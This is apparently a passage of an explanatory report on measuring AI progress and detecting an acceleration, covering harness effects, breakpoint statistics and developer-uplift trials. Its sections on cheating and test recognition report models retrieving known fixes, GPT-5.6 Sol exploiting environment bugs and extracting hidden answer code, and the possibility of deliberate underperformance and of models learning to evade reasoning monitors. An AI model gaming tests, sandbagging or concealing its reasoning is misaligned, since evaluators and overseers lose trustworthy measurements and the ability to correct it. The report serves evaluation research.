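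TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how easily people confuse the two conditions. News reports, including TNW's own, widely compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The gain is 55 points if both models use the Standard harness and 92 points in the mixed comparison. In odds, these gains are about 4 doublings and more than 13, so the mixed comparison makes progress look about three times as large on that scale.

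A fixed token budget can also distort scores more as models improve. Until November 2025, Epoch AI's budget for FrontierMath was a tenth of its present size. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that it raised the budget because models were exceeding it increasingly often. The old limit hardly affected models that gave up early, but it cut off newer ones that could have used more tokens. This is the late error from the table, and it could have hidden an acceleration. A tester can watch for it by reporting the share of attempts that hit the limit. If that share rises from one model to the next, the scores are becoming less comparable.

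Technical failures are most common when testers hurry to evaluate a new model. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4 when Epoch AI tested it in July 2025, but 8 of the 48 attempts had connection errors, which Epoch AI generally graded as wrong. When testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI ran into timeouts in its own software, so it entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is a tester's effort to get the best performance out of a model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much a test can understate a model's ability. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations, as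 it does in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the later results for Astra support its explanation. ARC Prize also had a good reason to use a minimal harness, because identical conditions make comparisons between different companies' models easier and fairer. But Sol's score with that harness was a poor estimate of what the model could do.

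Outsiders can't always tell what produced a higher score. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a commenter from Epoch AI reports that in FrontierMath's early days, o3-mini scored 11% in Epoch's evaluation, compared with at least 25% in OpenAI's announcement. The commenter suspected that the higher score came from extra computing power, tools, a different harness or voting among several answers, but did not know which.

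Weak elicitation leaves the slope roughly unchanged if it lowers every model's score by the same amount. But if testers discover a better method and apply it only to the newest model, scores can appear to accelerate. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 reaches 99.95% with the company's own harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is right, Opus 5 could already finish these games in July with good software. A series that went from Opus 5's 30% to Astra's 99.9% would then count the gain from better software as two months of progress in models. Testers can check for this by running older models with the new harness too.

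### Cheating during the test

A model that hasn't memorized an answer may still be able to look it up. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved, the model had retrieved the existing fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted web access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks unaided. Grading every retrieved fix as a failure would therefore have understated the model's ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because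 some models copied solutions.

METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with its usual harness. METR counts both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways. The last column of the table compares each result with Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, assuming the two models came out four and a half months apart.

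| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No growth |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.8 months |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – | 1 month or less |

Time horizons had recently been doubling about every four months. Depending on how METR grades cheating, Sol's attempts suggest that progress had stopped or become four times as fast. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. That figure is probably too low, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success gives too high a figure. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long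 tasks that matter most.

If each generation of models cheats more than the last, METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes progress look slower than it is and could hide an acceleration. Counting cheating as success has the opposite effect. An evaluator should publish both figures, because a claim that holds under both rules is much stronger.

None of the three figures was robust, so METR relied on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That was reasonable for assessing the risk from one model. But relying on the trend would be circular in a test for a takeoff, because someone who rejects high scores for being above the trend can never discover that the trend has changed.

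A better remedy is to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how much models cheat. If a tester adds a warning against cheating, older models should get the same warning.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use. METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model might deliberately score below its ability, although awareness alone doesn't make a score wrong, since students also know when they are taking an exam. If deliberate underperformance began with one generation of models, the newest scores would be too low at the time an observer most needed accurate ones.

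METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically (*Progress Report*, 2025). The review also found many cases of cheating, so it could detect at least some kinds of misconduct. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

The method depends on the written reasoning reliably showing what the model is doing. METR tested this by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the clue. This is encouraging for monitoring complicated behaviour, but METR's results suggest that monitoring is less reliable for simpler behaviour.

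METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. It credits OpenAI in particular for not training the model against its written reasoning, because such training could have taught the model to conceal its intentions. METR would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to evade detection. It says that without deep access to the developer's internal systems, a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle whether a model has learned to do this.

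Evaluators can sometimes judge deliberate underperformance unlikely, but they can't rule it out in general. It would be a useful warning sign if a model did much better in its developer's daily work than in tests of similar work. Weak elicitation would produce the same gap, so evaluators should try to improve the harness before suspecting the model of underperforming deliberately.

### A record that keeps scores comparable

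Epoch AI's changelog for the old FrontierMath is a good example of the record an evaluator needs. Epoch AI gives the benchmark a new version number after each change, even a software upgrade. In January 2026, it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. It regraded the answers to one, which was possible only because it had saved them. For the other, it gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10%, then adjusted their scores.

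The record should state the budget in units that others can reproduce. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gives every AI the same 68 unsolved mathematics problems and a budget of $300 for each. A fixed dollar budget shows what a customer can get for the money, but it buys more computation as prices fall. Recording tokens as well would show how much of a gain came from cheaper computation.

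At least some test items should be private, and evaluators should record who has seen them. They should also record any commercial arrangements. For example, METR discloses that OpenAI had to approve its report on Sol and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

A single run is a rather unreliable measurement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems on the ChatGPT website and six in Epoch AI's own harness, but only four were the same. Repeated runs reduce this random variation, but not the error from a small or unrepresentative set of problems. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and a published series should always include such ranges.

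Using the same harness keeps scores comparable, but a harness from 2025 may suit newer models less and less. An evaluator can avoid this problem by keeping two series of scores, one with a fixed harness and one with the best available. ARC Prize now reports scores from both of its harnesses. The second series matters for detecting a takeoff because AI models can help improve the software around them. For example, in another harness that let it run code, Astra wrote its own map readers, planners and search programs for the games.

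Whenever the harness or the problems change, the evaluator should test several older models under the new conditions. Suppose an old model scored 40 before the change and scores 50 after it, while a new model scores 65. Under the same conditions, the new model leads by 15 points, not 25. Testing one old model is not enough to establish the correction, because a stronger model may benefit more from a better harness than a weaker one. Developers withdraw old models from service, so the evaluator needs an agreement for continued access or should include models that anyone can download and keep.

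## Finding a change of rate in a series of scores

Once the scores in a series are comparable, detecting a takeoff means checking whether a line that bends upwards at some date fits them better than a single straight line. The date of the bend is the breakpoint, and the acceleration factor compares the slopes before and after it.

### Fitting one line, then two

The observer first has to decide which models belong in the series. Small, cheap models reveal little about how far the technology has advanced, so most analyses keep only frontier models. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared four ways to do this. The first keeps every model that outscored all earlier ones when it came out. The second keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two assign a score to every day, either by holding the best score flat until the next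 record or by drawing a straight line from one record to the next.

The choice matters because a record score is often partly luck. If random error in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of three equally capable models will score about 1.7 points too high on average, and the best of ten about 3.1 points too high. Going from three rival models to ten therefore raises the record by about 1.4 points, even if no model is any better. Epoch AI's main conclusions were the same under all four methods.

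The next step is to fit the line:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is time and T is the breakpoint. The slope is b before T and b + c after it, so the acceleration factor is (b + c)/b. Setting c to 0 gives a single straight line. For each T, least squares finds the values of a, b and c with the smallest sum of squared errors. A computer tries thousands of values of T and keeps the one with the smallest sum.

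The bent line can never fit worse than the straight one, since it can copy it exactly. A fair comparison therefore has to penalise the bent line for being more flexible. Two common scores do this, and for both of them lower is better:

AIC = n ln(S/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n

In these formulas, n is the number of data points, S is the sum of squared errors, and k is the number of fitted quantities, which is 2 for the straight line and 4 for the bent one. With 17 data points, the bent line's S must be more than 21% below the straight line's to give a lower AIC, and more than 28% below it to give a lower BIC.

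The last step is to compute an interval for the acceleration factor, usually with a bootstrap. The observer draws a new dataset of the same size at random from the real one, allowing repeats, and refits everything, including the breakpoint. After a few thousand rounds, the range containing the middle 90% of the factors is a 90% interval.

### Why searching for a break produces false ones

Suppose progress is steady, and a test for a break on one date, named in advance, has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If an observer tests ten dates and keeps the one that looks most like a break, the chance of a false alarm is between 5% and 40%. It would be 40% if the tests were independent, but neighbouring dates share most of their data. AIC and BIC treat the breakpoint as one more fitted quantity, which may be too small a penalty for a date picked out of thousands.

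The bootstrap does not solve this problem, because if the real data contain a bend that arose by chance, most of the resampled datasets will contain it too. A better check is to generate many artificial series with a straight trend and the same amount of scatter as the real data, run the whole search on each, and count how often it produces a factor as large as the one found in the real data.

The choice of break date also affects the estimated speed-up. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports two of Anthropic's fits to its own index, the AECI, for models up to Claude Mythos Preview. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With a break at Opus 4.6, one model later, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The estimate of 67.4 depends almost entirely on the difference in score between two models released two months apart.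 If each score had a random error of 2 points, the slope between those two models would have a standard error of 17 points a year.

Checking for a change in rate every month raises the risk of a false alarm, because each check is another chance for one. Trying several indexes, starting dates and definitions of the frontier, then reporting the most striking result, also raises the risk.

### A doubled pace, month by month

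Suppose, as an invented example, that the best score rises by 14 points a year until the pace suddenly doubles to 28. The new trend is then 3.5 points above the old one after three months and 7 points above it after six. A new frontier model comes out every two months, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. For simplicity, we also assume that we know the old trend exactly.

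| Months since the change | Gap between the trends | Chance that the new model scores over 4 points above the old trend | Range of 95% of estimates of the acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 20% | 0.3–3.7 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 63% | 1.2–2.8 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 93% | 1.6–2.4 |
| 8 | 9.3 | Over 99% | 1.7–2.3 |

We learn almost nothing from the first model after the change. If we raise the alarm whenever a model scores more than 4 points above the old trend, we have a 71% chance of doing so by month four and a 98% chance by month six. The same rule gives a false alarm in about 13% of years when nothing has changed, because each of the year's six models has a 2.3% chance of scoring that high by luck.

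We can do better by adding up the evidence, as factories do when monitoring a production line. For each new model, we take its lead over the old trend, subtract 1 point and add the result to a running total, which we reset to zero if it becomes negative. We raise the alarm when the total passes 8. If every score were exactly on the new trend, the total would be 1.3, then 5, then 11, so the alarm would come in month six. If the pace had not changed, there would be a false alarm about once in 330 models, compared with once in 44 under the simpler rule.

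The range of factors in the table depends on the noise, the extra slope and the number of models. The squared standard error of the new slope is the squared noise divided by the sum of the squared times since the break, and that sum grows roughly with the cube of the waiting time. The wait for a given degree of confidence is therefore roughly proportional to

(noise / extra slope)^(2/3) / (models per year)^(1/3)

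Halving the noise shortens the wait by 37%. Doubling the number of models shortens it by only 21%.

A gradual change takes longer to notice than a sudden one. If the pace rises evenly from 14 to 28 points a year over twelve months, the score is only 1.75 points above the old trend after six months and takes the full year to get 7 points above it.

### Detection in simulated data

Ho and colleagues tested breakpoint detection on artificial data, so they knew whether a real acceleration had occurred. In the example in their appendix, 600 models are released at random dates between 2020 and 2030. Capability rises in a straight line until the start of 2027, when the pace doubles. Each model's capability also includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 units, which is about 1.2 points on the ECI.

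The researchers also created 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rises at the old pace throughout. Each model takes a random quarter of them, and scores below 5% or above 95% are discarded. The researchers then estimate capabilities from the remaining scores, as they do for real models, and fit a bent line to the frontier, estimating the breakpoint from the data. They count an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes exceeds a set threshold.

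With moderate noise and all models accelerating, the procedure detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on this delay. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, which is close to the factor of 4 that the rule above predicts for eight times as much noise. The share of models that accelerated came second. Detection was 27% faster when all of them did than when only a quarter did. (The appendix gives a tenth for the narrow case.)

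The size of the acceleration had little effect on how soon the procedure detected it, which surprised the researchers. A fourfold acceleration was detected only slightly sooner than a twofold or an eightfold one. By the rule above, it should take about half as long to detect as a twofold one, because it adds three times as much slope. One possible reason is that benchmark difficulty did not rise any faster, so rapidly improving models soon scored above 95% on many benchmarks, and the researchers discarded those results. If so, a very fast takeoff would be somewhat harder to detect because models would soon score too high on the available tests for the results to be useful.

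When simulated data contained no acceleration, the procedure still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. This false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a takeoff has begun, and the procedure never misses a real one. An alarm would raise that probability to only 23% at the average false-alarm rate, and to 44% at the lowest. Under the rule for weighing the two kinds of mistake, probabilities in this range could justify more testing and outside review, but probably not a long pause.

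Ho and colleagues recommend using the procedure alongside other evidence to flag cases for investigation. They call it fairly ad hoc and suggest that methods from sequential testing, which allow for repeated checks, might be more reliable. The running total in the illustration above is a simple method of this kind. They also note that they simulated a single sharp break, whereas real accelerations may be more continuous.

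The delay of two to three months is close to a best case, because the simulation had 60 models a year, all tested as soon as they existed. But a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. METR then needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, and it skips some models. Its page of estimates lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

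### How much of a takeoff is over before the alarm

A three-month delay in detecting a takeoff uses up 5% of one that lasts five years, which leaves plenty of time to check the result and respond. The same delay uses up a quarter of a one-year takeoff and half of a six-month one. In the six-month case, a second check that takes another three months will finish as the takeoff ends.

A takeoff that lasts a few weeks could begin and end between two public releases. No statistical method would help then, because there would be no data points from that period to fit. Only the developer could notice the takeoff, by testing unfinished models every few days during training, using tests that are quick to run and hard enough not to saturate.

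If progress became ten times as fast, a three-month delay would cover two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Such a speedup is plausible by the field's standards. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automated research produces many years of progress in months. Breakpoint detection therefore gives reasonable warning of a takeoff that lasts years, late warning of one that lasts months, and no useful warning of anything shorter.

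### A step, a temporary rise and a lasting change

Even a correct alarm shows only that recent scores are higher than the old trend predicted. Progress may have jumped once and then returned to its old pace (a step), sped up for a while (a temporary rise), or sped up permanently (a lasting change of slope). The table shows invented gains for each case.

| Half-year | Step | Temporary rise | Lasting change |
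|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| **Total** | **42** | **49** | **56** |

At the end of the third half-year, the three cases are identical. A step can be distinguished in the fourth half-year, and a temporary rise only in the fifth. In general, no waiting period is long enough to rule out a temporary rise, since a rise that has lasted three years could still end in the fourth year.

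The procedure above also assumes that the two lines meet at the breakpoint, which rules out a step, meaning a sudden jump in level. To allow for one, we have to fit the level after the change as well as the slope. In the illustration with a model every two months, we then reach the precision we had in month four only in month eight. Until then, an observer who ignores the possibility of a step will probably mistake a single exceptional model for a change of rate.

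Mythos shows how hard this can be. On Anthropic's index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations. The result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the public index. The company might also have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat every few months. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. Or the model might have learned general skills, or Anthropic's researchers might have become much more productive, in which case the faster pace should continue. Todd thought a fluke, catching up, or a one-off increase in compute most plausible, but could not rule out the other explanations.

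Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two major models would also be above the trend. That is the right test, because after a step they would lie on a line parallel to the old one, while after a lasting change in slope they would be further and further above it. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could be read as a step at Mythos, but argues that Anthropic's later unreleased models fit a change in slope better.

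### Did progress speed up in April 2024?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies the full procedure to real data. It covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record. The analysis tested 5,000 possible breakpoints, leaving out the first and last tenths of the period, and selected April 8, 2024.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
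| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Acceleration factor | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 8, 2024 | March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024 |

The bent line had a lower (better) AIC than the straight line, 43.6 compared with 48.8. This implies that the bend reduced the sum of squared errors by about 42%, twice the reduction needed for a better AIC. The bent line also had the lower BIC, 47.0 compared with 50.4. In the resampled datasets, it had the better AIC 90% of the time and the better BIC about 80% of the time.

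This is fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but poor evidence of when or by how much. The interval for the date covers 17 months. The early scores are also uncertain. The interval for GPT-4, released in March 2023, runs from 114.6 to 132.7. The slope before the break depends heavily on such scores, and any error in that slope affects the acceleration factor.

Ho and colleagues had also found a break in April 2024, with a factor of 1.95, just below their alarm threshold of 2. Their result adds little independent support, because they used largely the same benchmarks and the same method. When they included sparser data from before 2023, the factor fell to about 1.7 and the break moved to the middle of 2024.

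Epoch AI's first analysis compared the bent line only with a straight one, so it could not distinguish a sudden change from a smooth acceleration. The April 2026 analysis tested how well eight kinds of curve, including an exponential and a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date, predicted scores not used to fit them. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, measured its errors over the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated this. This is a stricter test than AIC or BIC, because a curve that bends to follow noise usually predicts badly.

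Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, so we can't tell from these data whether AI progress changed pace once or is still speeding up.

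The date seems to conflict with this explanation, because OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same problem for time horizons. A bent line fitted to them puts the change in February or March 2024, and several models that don't reason at length are already on the faster trend.

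Part of the conflict may come from the method, which fits two lines that have to meet and so cannot reproduce a sudden jump. Suppose the index had risen 8 points a year until September 2024, jumped 3 points, and then risen 15 points a year. If we extend the new line backwards, it crosses the old one about five months earlier, in April. A 3-point jump with the first reasoning models would be enough to move the estimated break to the date that Epoch AI found. But this cannot explain why earlier models were already on the faster trend, so better training of ordinary models probably contributed too.

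### Was the faster pace only temporary?

One objection is that the acceleration is real but temporary. Reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning, which used very little computing power at first, so its share could grow much faster than the total. For example, a developer might use 99 units of computing power for other training and 1 for reinforcement learning, then multiply the amount for reinforcement learning by ten every year.

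| Year | Reinforcement learning | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 109 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 | 199 | 83% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,099 | 452% |

*METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning costs almost nothing and that a rich company can afford the second, but that the third requires more than five times the whole previous budget. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total spending, so its extra contribution to the pace of progress fades. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

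The slowdown had not appeared in the public index by September 2026, when the best scores were still rising by about 14 points a year. By then the faster pace had lasted about two years, so a single step in 2024 is no longer enough to explain it. A temporary rise remains possible, because the forecast runs to the end of 2027. Another source of progress could also take over as this one fades, and scores alone would not reveal the change because the slope would stay the same.

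A second objection, made in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, is that the ECI and the time horizons may share a measurement artefact, so their agreement that progress accelerated in 2024 does not confirm that general ability did. This is plausible because both rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and developers began to train intensively on such tasks at about that time.

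Epoch AI's fourth measure, an index made from WeirdML's unusual machine-learning problems, gives the objection some support because a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for those conditions. But the index includes only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real change. The most defensible conclusion is that progress in programming and mathematics sped up markedly during 2024, and that nobody has shown the same for abilities that are harder to grade.

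### Three doubling times from one series

METR's time horizons appear to show the acceleration more simply. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling time for three starting dates, on both the original tasks and the larger suite that replaced them. The last column converts the newer figures into growth per year.

| Models released since | Original suite | Newer suite | Growth per year on the newer suite |
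|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

An acceleration factor should compare the years before a break with the years after it. The ratio of 196 to 89, about 2.2, doesn't do this because the three periods overlap. The period since 2019 includes all the fast years since 2024, so if the change is real, the ratio understates it. With separate periods, METR's original study suggested that the doubling time had fallen from seven months to four in 2024, a factor of 1.75. Epoch AI fitted a bent line to METR's data and found a factor of only 1.4, with the break in October 2024.

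Starting later also leaves fewer models, so chance affects the estimate more. The first estimate for the period since 2024 used six data points, and METR's table gives no interval for either of the two later estimates.

Moving the starting date by only a few months can greatly change the measured rate of progress. METR's newer estimates put the horizons of the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 at 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon doubled every 151 days if we measure from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, but every 116 days if we start from the second. The later start makes progress look 30% faster only because it leaves out eight months in which the record barely rose.

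A slow period before a change of rate inflates the acceleration factor, which is the later pace divided by the earlier one. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast, but warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Fixing a multi-year baseline before the analysis begins reduces this risk but cannot remove it.

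Changing the tasks affected the measured trend about as much as changing the starting date by a few months. For the period since 2023, the newer suite shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131, which makes progress look 26% faster. This is mainly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for the GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. METR considers the new suite better overall, but thinks its mix of difficulty, and therefore its trend, is probably slightly different.

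The three doubling times also cannot show whether the acceleration is continuing. Later starting dates would give shorter doubling times whether the pace changed once, in 2024, or rises a little every year. To tell these apart, we need to keep the starting date fixed and see whether the doubling time keeps falling as new models are added. A chart by Poleg, which uses a later version of METR's results with models up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 129 days for the period since 2023, compared with 131 in January. This difference is no sign of further acceleration, but a few new models could hardly have changed the average much, and the best of them were close to the 16 hours beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

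## Checking the scores against the pace of AI research

Even when test scores are clearly accelerating, we can't tell why from the scores alone. The developers may be buying computing power faster, hiring more researchers or using better training data, or their models may be doing much of the research. Only the last would give us reason to expect the pace to keep rising by itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and argues that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

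Such evidence could also come before public scores start to rise faster, because a large model takes months to train and test. If AI speeds up a laboratory's research in March, the scores may not reflect it until the autumn.

### Timing developers with and without AI

Uplift is how much faster people work with AI than without it, and the cleanest way to measure it is a randomized trial. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterward, the developers still believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which suggests that people's estimates of their own uplift are weak evidence.

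METR began a larger trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence interval runs from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both results are consistent with no effect.

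METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and because the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

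Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to 9.5 hours each and the other two to one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 78, a saving of 22%. If the developer leaves those two out of the trial, it will show a saving of only 5%.

As AI improves, developers will probably hold back more tasks, which would increase the error and could hide an acceleration. Some developers also ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken them. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and trials in which everyone gets the same tasks. Assigning the tasks would stop developers from choosing which ones to include, but the results would be less representative of their actual work.

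### How much of the research AI does

A company can also measure how much of its work AI does. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites another Anthropic figure, that each engineer adds roughly eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024.

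Both figures are easy to collect, but neither measures research. An AI can write thousands of lines for an experiment that a good researcher would have skipped. The share of code also can't go above 100%, so it can't rise much further even if research speeds up more.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more of the research process by classifying the company's AI research according to Claude's role in it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of this work under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February. Naam adds that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks but completed none autonomously.

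This is a large change in six months, and no public benchmark could have revealed it. But Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the index could rise just because a newer model gives higher ratings to the same work. The company could check for this by using the same model to rate samples from both months. Another limitation is that the index measures who leads the work, not how fast it gets done.

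OpenAI records how often its agents finish real research tasks, with and without human help. The table of its success rates showed that agents became at least twice as likely during 2026 to finish tasks that take people two to eight hours. But the length of task they could finish 80% of the time barely changed. According to Naam, it averaged about 15 minutes over the first seven months of the year, and July was close to that average. Even on tasks under 15 minutes, agents succeeded without human intervention only 86% of the time. Researchers may have assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some progress. Still, agents with this success rate on short tasks are far from being able to run a research programme.

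Even so, OpenAI's researchers are using agents far more. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from the company showing the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Spending is an input to research and can rise simply because a company relaxes its budgets, but it is still worth tracking because researchers are unlikely to keep paying for agents that don't help them.

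### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

Suppose coding takes up 80 days of a 100-day project, and AI makes it ten times as fast. The coding then takes 8 days and everything else still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times as fast. If the coding took no time, the project would go only five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude began to write code faster than people could review it. Likewise, if the 26% of research that Claude led took no time, research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

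The limit on uplift rises steeply as AI takes over the last few tasks. It is 5 times when AI does 80% of the work instantly, 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. Uplift could therefore stay modest for a long time and then rise sharply within months, so low uplift today is only weak evidence that a takeoff is far away.

Research also needs computing power for experiments, and making staff faster does not add any. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on staff indicates how strongly total research effort responds to their productivity. With a share of one-third, making staff four times as productive multiplies research effort by only about 1.6 (4^(1/3)).

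### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures what research produces, apart from the effect of computing power. It is the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given capability, so it doubles when developers can match an old model with half the computation. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2 on one standard measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

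Estimates of how quickly language models in general become more efficient vary a great deal. One study finds that efficiency triples every year in pretraining alone. For the whole process of making a model, one estimate is 3.5-fold a year and another is tenfold. Efficiency is hard to estimate partly because researchers calculate it as the improvement left over after they account for computing power, and outsiders have had poor estimates of the computation behind leading models since 2024. Suppose an old model took 100 units of computation and we believe a new one matched it with 10. We would credit the algorithms with a tenfold improvement, but if the new model really took 20 units, the improvement was only fivefold.

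Some improvements also work only at large scale. One study finds gains of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, where capability equals the training computation T multiplied by the smaller of T and the efficiency A. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further has no effect until the developer has more computing power. In that case, AI could invent much better algorithms without causing a takeoff.

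If algorithmic efficiency began to grow faster, extra training computation could not fully explain an AI system's improvement. But the faster growth could still come from more staff or more experiments, since frontier laboratories have been doubling or tripling their staff each year. We therefore have to compare the growth in efficiency with the growth in research effort.

### When the loop sustains itself

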